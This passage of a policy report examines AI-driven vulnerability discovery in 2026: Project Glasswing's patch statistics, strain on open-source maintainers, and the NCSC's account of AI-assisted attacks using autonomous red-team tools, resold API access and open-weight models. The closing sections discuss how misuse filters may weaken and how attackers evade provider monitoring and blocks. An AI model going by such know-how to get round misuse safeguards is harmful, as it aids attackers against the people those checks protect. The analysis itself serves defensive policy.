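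The case for blocking a task also depends on which other models can do it. If the only alternative is another company's guarded model, both companies could block the task. Once an open-weight model can do it reliably, there is a good argument for unblocking routine vulnerability discovery and simple demonstrations, but not the difficult exploits that only the leading models can build.

### Project Glasswing's head start

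Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 so that they could fix their software before attackers had a comparable model. By 22 May, the partners and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Palo Alto Networks included over five times as many patches as usual in one release.

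Fixing open-source software went much more slowly. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. It was still early, since maintainers conventionally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, but some had already asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they needed more time to design patches. By contrast, businesses using a weaker model, Opus 4.7, to scan their own code had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. They owned the code and had paid staff to repair it.

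Anthropic's open-source findings totalled 37,966 by 2 November. VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, counted only 217 of these as fixed, 15 more than in September. Cornelißen points out that Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 findings for which maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they answered Anthropic's report. This broader count was 421 in September, so it rose by about 200, far less than the nearly 12,000 findings Anthropic added over the same two months.

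Neither count includes what partners such as Microsoft fixed in their own products, which may be most of the benefit. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier responded to the May figures by complaining that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. Anthropic withheld them because details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. It could publish more once the patches are widely installed, and outsiders could then judge the project properly.

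Human time is the main limit on fixing flaws. By November, outside security firms had checked only about 17% of the findings. Cornelißen runs his own much smaller AI search, which verifies every flaw before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. He has a stake in the comparison, and the flaws it found may have been easier to fix, but the comparison suggests that sending fewer, better reports would help.

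Delay also reduces defenders' head start. In September, Garrity found that maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. By November, Anthropic had marked more than 1,600 findings as duplicates, up from two in September. Some of that increase may be due to late record-keeping, but if other people keep finding the same flaws, some attackers probably can too.

VulnCheck found evidence of real attacks on only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But we would also expect few attacks if the project had worked and users had patched the flaws before attackers learned of them. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a comparable set of flaws that nobody had disclosed early.

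A patch protects only those who install it. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, and attackers can start work on an exploit as soon as the patch appears, because it shows them where the flaw is. A large company may update within a day, but a school with one part-time technician may remain exposed for months.

IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* described Glasswing as limited at launch to a few major technology companies. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, mostly critical infrastructure providers. Starting with widely used software made sense because one fix can protect millions of people. But volunteer maintainers received many of the reports without a comparable increase in staff. The foundation that coordinates vulnerability reports for many JavaScript projects paused all security work for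 almost three weeks in September and October so its volunteers could rest, yet still published a record 34 vulnerabilities in September (Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*). For these projects, paying people to write patches would probably help more than widening access to a model that finds flaws.

### Cheap models and resold access

While defenders worked through these reports, attackers were also adopting AI. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers used software originally built for red teams, which lets a model carry out many steps of an attack by itself. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used in an intrusion at the European Commission in October. The NCSC attributed the low cost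 of these attacks to the availability of the tools and of "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

The NCSC found that AI let attackers exploit familiar kinds of flaw faster, more cheaply and more thoroughly. A forgotten password key that might have gone unnoticed for years could now be found in minutes. Ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen. The rise may partly reflect better detection, since these tools generate a lot of conspicuous network activity, but the NCSC expects that future tools could be stealthier.

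A block on building difficult exploits would have stopped few of these attacks, because most of the autumn's victims had left easier ways in, such as a forgotten key that an attacker can use without an exploit. The block still protects well-maintained systems, whose remaining flaws are hard to exploit. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, overstates the case if he means that restricting Mythos no longer matters, since open-weight models still trailed on the hardest exploits a month after he wrote.

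Filters that look for dangerous techniques may also become less useful. In its records of misuse, Anthropic found that the highest-risk attackers asked for different techniques from the rest. It expects that as more attackers use the same techniques, the highest-risk ones will instead differ in the software they build around the model to link the stages of an attack. Providers would then have to rely more on monitoring across many requests.

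The NCSC named two sources of cheap help for attackers, resold access to AI models and open-weight models, which call for different responses. Providers can monitor and ban the accounts behind resold access, but they can't stop an attacker who runs an open-weight model on his own computer. Only the target's defenses can hinder him then, such as installing software updates promptly, requiring a second proof of identity at login, and having staff who notice signs of an attack.
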